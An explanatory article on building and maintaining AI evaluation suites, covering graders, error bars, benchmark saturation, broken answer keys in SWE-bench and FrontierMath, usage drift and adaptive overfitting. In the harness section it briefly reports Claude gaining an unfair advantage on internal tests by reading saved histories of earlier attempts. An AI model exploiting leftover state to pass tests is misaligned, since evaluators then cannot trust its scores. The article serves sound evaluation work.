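# Keeping AI evaluation suites current: refreshing tests, trying models on real traffic and learning from incidents

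## What an evaluation suite is and what it is used for

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests for judging an AI model, along with the graders and software that run them. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run suites on each new version before releasing it, and government institutes and private auditors run suites on the same models. A model's behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, so nobody can work it out by reading the code, and a change that fixes one fault can create another. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a team without a suite waits for users to complain, reproduces the fault by hand, fixes it and hopes that nothing else broke.

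The field has no settled vocabulary. When the US standards institute NIST published a draft guide to automated testing in January 2026, it asked readers in its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which common terms still needed a definition. NAAIMES, an international network on AI measurement whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a set of tests in its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and warns that other people call this a "benchmark". A single test may be called an item, task, test case, sample or example. The following invented case shows what the main terms refer to.

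### One item, from prompt to release decision

Suppose a chain of pharmacies runs a chatbot, and a parent types, "My son is four. How much paracetamol can I give him?" The company turns the question into an **item**, which is one test question, prompt or task. A pharmacist writes down that a passing response must give the dose for that age (say 240 mg), the wait before the next dose and the maximum for a day. A flat refusal fails. Anthropic suggests that such criteria should be worded so that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. "The response is responsible" would fail this test, since one pharmacist might insist on sending the parent to a doctor and another might not.

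The **grader** is the rule, program, person or model that decides whether a response passes. A short program could search the response for "240 mg". That costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time, but it would fail a response that gave the same dose as 10 ml of a syrup containing 120 mg per 5 ml. A second language model, working from a written list of criteria (a rubric), could recognise that the two doses are equal. It costs more and its verdicts can change from run to run, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare them with human judgements on a representative sample. The company checks the other graders against human experts, who are too slow and expensive to grade everything. One item can have several graders, and the company must choose how to combine their verdicts. For a medicine it would sensibly require all of them to pass, because a response with the right dose but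 the wrong interval should not get partial credit.

The **harness** is the software that presents items to a model and gives it tools, context and limits. Here it would supply the live chatbot's standing instructions and let the model look up medicine leaflets. If the harness leaves out the lookup tool, the test measures a different product from the one customers use. The harness should also start every attempt from a clean state. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

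Responses vary, so the harness runs the same question several times, and each attempt is called a trial. If the model passes three trials in four, the chance that at least one of three new trials succeeds is $1 - 0.25^3$, about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is $0.75^3$, about 42%. Engineers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of trials. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care about pass@k, but the pharmacy should look at pass^k, since each response goes to a different parent.

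The dose question and 399 others make up the **suite**. Some concern other medicines, some concern pregnancy, and in some the customer has already taken too much. A few should not get the ordinary answer, such as a message from someone who seems to be planning an overdose. Without those, a model that gives anyone a dose would score well. Anthropic had the same problem with web search and wrote some questions that need a search (the weather) and some that do not (who founded Apple).

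The new version passes 360 of the 400 items, an aggregate score of 90%. The score would be the same whether the 40 failures were scattered across the suite or all concerned children's doses, which is why NAAIMES mentions worst-case statistics as the better choice for assessing risk. Suppose the company requires a release to score at least 88% overall and have no failures on children's doses. The new version meets the first requirement but fails our paracetamol item, so the company does not release it.

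El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluation results should serve as conditions on approval, rollback and the granting of autonomy. They infer that thresholds and grading logic must be open to audit. They also separate evaluation from risk assessment. Somebody first has to decide which harms are unacceptable, and the suite then tests whether and how often those harms occur. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't describe any one developer's release gate. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but leaves the providers to work out which tests those are.

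### Public benchmarks and internal suites

A public benchmark is a suite that its makers publish so that others can run it on any model. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed benchmark as a set of prompts, a set of expected outputs, and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known example. Its prompts are real bug reports from Python projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing software tests without breaking tests that already passed.

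Benchmarks of this kind exist mainly for comparison. A buyer choosing between two models wants both scored on the same items by the same graders. The case for also using the same prompts is less clear. NAAIMES proposes holding the grading constant in every comparison but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do, because wording that suits one model may hinder another.

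An internal suite has the narrower purpose of deciding whether a particular version of a product can be released. Its items come from the product's bug tracker and support queue. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple items drawn from real failures are enough to begin with. The first tests for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, covered narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later tests covered harder ones such as over-engineering.

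The two differ more in use than in content, since a developer can put a public benchmark into its release gate. But publishing a test affects how far its scores can be trusted. Outsiders can inspect public items and repeat the run, but those items are also on the web, where they can end up in a model's training data (contamination). Private items are safer from that, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. Third-party evaluators often have to start from public material. NAAIMES tells them to check first whether the leading models already score close together near the top of the scale (saturation).

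### Capability tests and regression tests

The meaning of a test score depends on which of two purposes the test serves, so a score of 30% can be good news and a score of 97% can be a cause for concern.

A **capability test** measures what a model can do. Anthropic recommends starting with items the model still struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and a team has something to improve and can measure its progress. If the pharmacy wants its chatbot to check a list of nine prescriptions for interactions, and today's model manages that for 30% of the lists, those lists make a suitable capability test.

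A **regression test** checks that behaviour which once worked, or was once fixed, still works. Nearly every item should pass, and a drop in the pass rate means that something broke. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* states that the main purpose of a suite is to give confidence that a new prompt, tool or model did not make the agent worse, and that this matters more than a gain of 2%. In a regression suite of 50 items, one failure takes the score from 100% to 98%, and knowing which item failed and why is more useful than knowing the score.

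Items can move from one use to the other. Once the chatbot handles nearly all of the nine-prescription lists, they are of little use for measuring its progress, and the company can keep them as regression tests. Anthropic calls this graduation.

In safety work, a higher capability score is often a warning. If the test items ask for steps in a cyberattack, for example, the developer hopes for a low score. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried seriously to get a high one by adjusting the prompts, the tools and the amount of reasoning the model may do. NAAIMES calls this capability elicitation and warns that without it, a test can miss abilities that a model has but does not display under its default settings.

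### The standard error of a score

The pharmacy's 90% is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a suite as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of questions. A second draw of 400 would give a somewhat different score even if the model stayed the same. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. Where each item simply passes or fails, and the items are independent of one another, it is

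$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $p$ the pass rate and $n$ the number of items. For the pharmacy this gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so from about 87% to 93%. Since $n$ sits under a square root, the company would need 1,600 items to halve the error.

Suppose the previous version scored 92% on the same items, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the company treats the two runs as unrelated, the error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.4^2}$, or roughly 2 points, so chance could easily produce a 2-point drop. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item instead. Models tend to fail on the same items, so much of the variation cancels out. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points. The 2-point drop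 would still not count as established, but a 3-point drop now would.

The formula gives wrong results in a few common situations. If a company runs five trials on each of 400 items, it should average the trials for each item and keep $n$ at 400 rather than 2,000, because trials of the same item are not independent. Ten questions about one leaflet, or one question in ten languages, are not independent either, so the formula will usually make the score look more precise than it is.

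The formula also misleads on regression suites when every item passes, because $p$ is then 1 and the standard error comes out as zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the formula for any small suite and recommend the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, or a Bayesian one. For 50 passes out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 100%, so a perfect score on a suite of that size is compatible with a model that fails one such question in fifteen.

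None of these methods can detect that the pool has changed. If customers now ask about a new weight-loss drug and the suite has no question about it, the interval around the 90% stays just as narrow.

### The maintenance cycle, and three terms that are easy to confuse

A test is stale when its score no longer measures what its users think it measures. Anthropic describes a suite as "a living artifact" that needs an owner, whose work is a repeating cycle. The team measures the model, then finds and replaces stale items. It then tries the candidate model on real use and turns what incidents reveal into new items.

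Two of the practices in this cycle share the word "canary", and people easily confuse one of them with a third practice, the shadow test.

A **canary string** is a unique marker that the makers of a test place in its files. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language-model tests, whose makers wanted developers to filter any document containing the string out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, that is strong evidence that its training data included such documents. As Chen and colleagues note, the method relies on goodwill, because it does not stop a developer who wants the test items in the training data.

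In a **canary release**, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on software engineering that is not specific to AI, defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation, and traces the name to the birds that miners carried to detect gas. The developer compares the small group, the canary, with everyone else, the control, to decide whether to continue the release or roll it back. This limits the damage a faulty version can do. If the version fails 20% of requests and only 5% of traffic reaches it, 1% of all requests fail.

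In a **shadow test**, the developer copies live requests to the new version and records its outputs, while users continue to receive only the old version's responses. If the new model in the pharmacy's chatbot gave a wrong paracetamol dose, a few parents would act on it in a canary release, but in a shadow test a pharmacist could find the error in the log before any parent read it.

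## How tests stop telling models apart, and how items turn out to be wrong

A test can become less useful even if nobody leaks it or trains a model on it. Suppose the pharmacy chain keeps its 400 items for two years and runs every new model on them. The first models pass between 60% and 80%, so the company can easily see which is best. Two years later, the five best models all pass between 95% and 97%, and the scores no longer help it choose. When its pharmacists read the remaining failures, they find several where the model was right and the official answer (the key) was wrong. The two problems tend to occur together because, as models learn to pass the sound items, the faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

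### How a test saturates

An item separates two models only if one passes it and the other fails it. Suppose all five models pass 370 of the pharmacy's items and fail another 10. Only the remaining 20 items separate any of the models, so the company is in effect comparing them on a 20-question test.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of testing, model an item's power to separate the best models as $d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$. Here $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the best models, and $\phi$ is a function that peaks where the two are equal. The term $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, for example because it appeared in training data. As $c$ rises, the easiest items lose this power first. Items that are far too hard don't have it yet, because every model fails them. Esposito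 and Zhang also assume that the cost of a new item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few experts can write one that the best models fail. They support this assumption with data on specialists from the labour platform micro1, but their model does not derive it.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the problem is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models have statistically similar scores that are close to the highest achievable in practice, and stagnated when those scores are similar but far from that level. If the top five models all score about 30%, for example, the benchmark is stagnated, and a new way of building models may separate them again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for the paper (2026) say this happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set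 of abstract puzzles. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because models can outperform people on a test and still differ from one another.

### The saturation index

To turn the definition into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and divide the gap by its standard error. They use the usual formula for the standard error, except that the square root of the number of items, $\sqrt{n}$, takes the place of $n$:

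$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to chance. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

If the best model scores 95% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.078, using the square root of 400, which is 20, as the number of items. That makes $R$ about 0.39 and $S$ about 0.86, which is high. With the same scores on 10,000 items, $S$ is about 0.48, which is moderate.

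Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate the results. But there is no statistical reason to treat 400 independent items as if they were 20. With all 400 in the formula, $R$ rises to about 1.72 and $S$ drops to about 0.05, which they would class as low saturation. A gap of 1.72 standard errors is still short of the 1.96 they require before they call two models different, so a test can have "low" saturation and still fail to separate its top five models.

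The index also has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in its place, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling, however low its score. Suppose the top scores on our 400 items were 33% and 30% instead. The gap is still three points, but chance variation is larger nearer the middle of the scale, and $S$ is about 0.96. By their definition this test is stagnated, yet its index value indicates more saturation than that of the test on which models score 95%. They acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores, so anyone who uses the index should also look at the scores.

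### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, mainly from large developers' model reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation.

I would put more trust in the ranking of the benchmarks than in the figure of 29.

When Akhtar and colleagues compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The share was 23.3% when they ignored test size and only 18.3% (11 of 60) when they used the full number of items. Most of the benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one, and the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92).

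They conclude that age and test size are the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the evidence on age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Age stood out in a regression that accounted for other properties, but that regression estimated the influence of nine kinds of property from only 60 benchmarks.

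The finding on test size is partly built into the method, because the formula for $S$ includes the number of items. In the example above, $S$ fell from 0.86 to 0.48 only because the test had more items. Larger tests do have finer resolution, but this already follows from the standard error, and the regression adds little independent support.

Akhtar and colleagues also report that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public ones, and advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of hiding the items. They found less saturation in expert-written benchmarks than in others of comparable age.

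### When a plateau is good news

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, many models scoring near the top may simply mean that models have mastered the skill. The pharmacy, for example, would be glad if every model on the market got every child's dose right. The company can then keep the test for regression testing.

The scores alone cannot show whether this has happened. One check is to write 50 harder questions on the same skill. If the five models tie near the top again, they have probably mastered the skill well enough for the pharmacy's purposes. If their scores spread out between 50% and 85%, the old test had become too easy to distinguish them.

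The distinction matters even more for tests of safe behaviour, because near-perfect scores look like proof of safety. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce abusive text, could not separate several versions of GPT. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that people went on using it widely after 2024.

A high score can also reflect a skill other than the one a test is named for. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions such as whether John or Mary is stronger when the text gives no information about either, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. TecnoAndroid's *Benchmark IA sotto accusa* reports an objection from Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford that a biased model could recognise the trick and pass, while an unbiased model that misread the question would fail. If he is right, models could saturate BBQ by getting better at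 reading, even if they became no less biased.

### Why a saturated test cannot rule out a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model could not guide someone through dangerous laboratory work. It tests an easier skill that the work would require, such as spotting mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. If the model scores 30% and trained biologists score 70%, the developer can argue that a model that fails at the easy part is unlikely to manage the whole. If the model scores 95%, the developer can't make that argument, because the test no longer puts an upper limit on what the model can do. A far more capable successor might score 95% too. The model may still be unable to guide the dangerous work, which has many other steps, but the developer has to build a harder test or act as if the capability were present.

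SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports, shows how this can affect a safety decision. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track dangerous capabilities, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. By February 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An evaluator could have taken this as a reassuring sign that models' ability to work alone was levelling off.

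That reading is safe only if the remaining failures are the models' fault rather than the test's. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. So OpenAI had good reason to examine the failures.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. In 2024 three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

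In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose. A model that fixes the fault with a function of another name fails with an import error. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. In one of these, a programmer on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults in a single change, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. The last 7 problems had other defects.

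The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and these should contain more than their share of flaws. The 82 defective problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. But models do pass some. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen them in training.

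OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and that two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%.

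Defects in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. Some tests are too strict and some prompts leave out requirements or mislead, but other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. By the engineers' count, at most 482 of the 731 tasks are sound. The best-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 that the engineers considered broken.

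OpenAI has an interest here, since its own models compete on these tests, but others had reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, once described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit.

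There is also evidence that SWE-bench Verified can be too generous. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of software projects in the benchmark to review patches (proposed code changes) written by AI models. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would turn down many patches that pass the benchmark's tests. A PR is a request to add a patch to a project. The study used four maintainers from three projects, which account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

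### Errors in FrontierMath and in physics tests

The SWE-bench tasks came from code that programmers wrote for other purposes, so some flaws are to be expected. But expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specifically for the benchmark and vetted them, and the hardest can take a researcher several days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

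The final count of faulty problems was higher, at 147 of 350, or 42%. On 12 June Epoch AI released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the 300 others, perhaps because the hardest problems were also the hardest to repair.

One likely reason so many errors survived in a famous benchmark is that a wrong answer key goes unnoticed while a problem is too hard for every model, since everyone expects the models to fail. The error shows only when models start giving the correct answer and lose marks for it. AI assistance has also made checking easier. OpenAI says models can now inspect prompts, tests and past attempts at a depth that was once impractical.

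Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists at Yale and elsewhere, both faculty members and graduate researchers, review model answers to questions from six physics benchmarks. They sorted each apparent failure into one of three groups. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a sound key. A grader error is a correct answer that the grader marked wrong. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or its key.

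A grader can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently from the key. In one question, four balls, each of weight $P$, are stacked, and the model must find the tension in a rope around the lower three. The key gives $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$ and the model answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the key's answer, but the grader compared only their form and gave the model zero.

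On the three benchmarks that draw on published exercises and problems, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader and 4 to the model. Across all six benchmarks, only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Scores rose sharply after the corrections, though the scores before and after were based on partly different questions.

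These proportions describe the failures of a very strong model, and an older model would have made more mistakes of its own. On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. This saves time, but it misses questions where a model's wrong answer was marked correct because it matched an error in the answer key.

Mistakes that make models look weaker would be more serious in a test for a dangerous capability than in a physics test, because a developer could conclude that its model lacks the capability when the grader has failed to recognise it.

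### Finding wrong items by looking at failures and disagreements

Having experts recheck every item is too expensive, so auditors need to know where to look. Questions that every model fails are a good place to start. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) tested this on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures in which ten people answered each question. At most three of the ten gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. One official answer was "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people had written.

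Difficulty alone is a poorer guide to which items are mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also examined AdVQA, whose makers kept questions that had fooled models. The researchers expected more disputed answers there than in VQA v2 but found fewer.

A medical audit from the same month is a fairer test of the method because it included questions that models get right. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys without seeing how other models had answered. It confirmed faults in 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. At least 59 (55%) of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed had faulty keys, compared with at most 6 (10%) of 60 questions picked at random from those that all twelve solved.

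The same audit suggests that faulty questions do little damage to rankings. When the researchers removed all 125 of them, every model gained two to three points, and the twelve models stayed in the same order except for two that had been tied. Faulty questions matter more when a model has to reach a threshold. The two tied models rose from 86.83% to almost 90%, so they would have failed the pharmacy's 88% requirement before the correction and passed it afterwards. Clinicians have not yet checked the auditor's judgements.

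Agreement between models can also reveal wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-established test of academic knowledge, to twelve models from three developers. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. But the method missed 51 of the 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had found among the same questions.

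Unanimity is weaker evidence when the models are weaker or the questions are harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which all eight of a system's candidate answers agreed. These unanimous answers were marked wrong 13.4% to 22.3% of the time on three benchmarks, and 79.0% of the time on a set of expert-level questions. Some of those may be errors in the keys, which is how Yue and Vance would have treated them until an expert had looked, but key errors are unlikely to explain a rate of 79%. A sensible auditor would use agreement among models to decide which items an expert should read first, and would not let the models change the key.

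### Answers that go out of date

A correct answer key can also go out of date. Suppose the medicines regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and the pharmacy forgets to update its suite. A new model that has learned the new limit would fail the item and an old model that hasn't would pass, so the suite would favour the more dangerous model.

Outdated answer keys are probably less common than ambiguous questions. In the medical audit, 60 of the questions on which leading models disagreed were faulty. Only 2 of those were outdated, while 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. But the auditor was a model whose own knowledge may have been out of date.

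*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers found mistakes in published EU laws that the EU later corrected. They wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the erroneous and corrected versions, and put them to five models without providing the documents. In 57% of the responses, the models gave neither answer. Of the 127 responses that gave one of the two, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one.

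On three of the questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. One question was about plastics that touch food. The corrected law makes a certain test mandatory, but all five models said it was not. If an evaluation suite had the old answer as its key, an auditor looking for disagreement between the models and the key would find none, and the item would look like one of the soundest in the suite. To catch the error, someone would have to check the law, which is much easier if the suite records the source of each answer and the date when somebody last checked it.

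### Changes in what people use a model for

Even if every answer key is correct, a suite can stop matching how customers use the product. Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's items concern a single medicine and 10% concern combinations, roughly matching what customers asked when the company wrote them. The model passes 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second, so its overall score is $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 60 = 91.5\%$. A year later, customers trust the chatbot with harder questions, and 40% of their questions are about combinations. The model still scores 91.5% on the suite, but its success rate with customers is $0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 60 = 81\%$. The company can correct for this by weighting each kind of item by its current share of traffic, but only for subjects the suite already covers.

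Coding tests may have a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, engineers judged that 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced colleague less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They judged that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. If a company gives its coding assistant a whole day's work at a time, it can learn little from a score on this benchmark about how well the assistant will do.

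*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025), a review of about 100 studies, criticises the habit of testing text models once and in isolation, when models increasingly work with people and other software. Some newer tests are based on real use. ShellBench, which covers everyday jobs with emails, calendars and receipts, drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. The agents tested broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts, and about 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still failed a safety check. In one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time.

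ShellBench is only indirect evidence of drift because it does not measure how quickly use has changed. A developer can measure drift in its own product by sorting a sample of recent requests by subject and comparing each subject's share of the sample with its share of the test suite.

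## Overfitting through repeated use of the same test

Even a suite with sound items, correct answer keys and an up-to-date mix of subjects can produce scores that are too high because of how a team uses it. The team runs a model, looks at the score, changes something and runs the suite again. After enough rounds, the team has chosen a model partly for its ability and partly for its luck on those particular items. Score gains that come from this selection and do not carry over to fresh items are called adaptive overfitting. Unlike contamination, it can happen even if no model ever trains on the items.

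### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose the pharmacy chain has enlarged its suite to 500 items, and its developers make 27 variants of the chatbot by changing its instructions and training settings. The changes have no effect on accuracy, so every variant would answer 80% of customers' questions correctly. The standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or 1.8 percentage points, so most variants score between 78% and 82%.

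But the company looks at the highest score. If the errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores is on average about 2.0 standard errors, or 3.6 points, above the true value. The winning variant scores about 83.6% on the suite and then gets 80% of customers' questions right. If the company requires 82% for a release, a single variant has about a 14% chance of reaching it by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is more than 98%.

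Further attempts add less and less. With 1,000 variants the winner's score would be about 5.8 points too high.

The variants usually come from the same base model and tend to fail on the same items, so their errors are rarely independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because shared luck raises or lowers all 27 scores equally. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 3.6 points to 2.5, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 1.1.

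The effect can be proportionally larger for rare failures. Suppose all 27 variants give a dangerous response to 2% of prompts, or an average of 10 failures in 500. The variant with the fewest failures will typically show about 4. A company that reported this result would understate the failure rate by more than half.

Choosing the top scorer can still be sensible. If the variants' true accuracies also differ, with a typical spread of 1.8 points, the winner will score about 5 points above the average, and about half of that lead will reflect higher true accuracy. The company's mistake would be to treat the winning score as an estimate of the winner's accuracy.

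### When each attempt depends on the last score

In the pharmacy example, the developers made all 27 variants before they saw any scores. For $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ items, a standard result limits the chance that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The exponential term limits the chance of a large error for one model, and multiplying by $k$ adds up those chances across all the models. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, which grows very slowly with the number of models. With 500 items and 95% confidence, the largest error is at most 8.4 points for 27 models and 10.3 points for 1,000.

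The result no longer applies once a developer designs the 28th variant after seeing the first 27 scores. That variant depends on the test items through those scores, so the items are no longer a random sample for evaluating it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much worse this overfitting can get.

Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test with 500 true-or-false questions. About half the sheets score 50% or more, and these beat chance by about 1.8 points on average. The contestant keeps only these sheets and answers each question by majority vote among them. Their small advantages add up, so the combined sheet scores about 60%, or about 69% if the contestant starts with 400 random sheets, but it would score 50% on new questions.

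The excess is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so quadrupling the number of sheets roughly doubles it. The contestant never sees the answer key and needs only reasonably exact scores. Rounding the scores prevents this only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt note that the competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack.

Analysts can do the same thing without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 attributes and a label for each case, all at random, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. They then followed a common procedure, keeping the attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and a separate holdout set, and combining the strongest into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier appeared more than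 63% accurate on the holdout set, because that set had already been used to choose the attributes.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program between the developers and the holdout set. The developers can do whatever they like with the training data. When they want to check a result, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program takes these steps:

1. It calculates the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
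2. It compares the gap between the two with a threshold, for example 4 points, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training-set accuracy. The developers learn only that their own figure roughly holds up.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

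The noise limits how much any single holdout item can affect an answer, so later models can't fit closely to particular items. The approach comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

The guarantee covers $m$ queries with a budget of $B$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value, as long as fewer than $B$ of the queries so far concerned results that were overfitted to the training set. The holdout set must have a size of order

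$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The holdout items must be a random sample from the population the developers care about, and the developers must have no other access to them. The number of queries, $m$, can be very large if few of them overfit, because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm.

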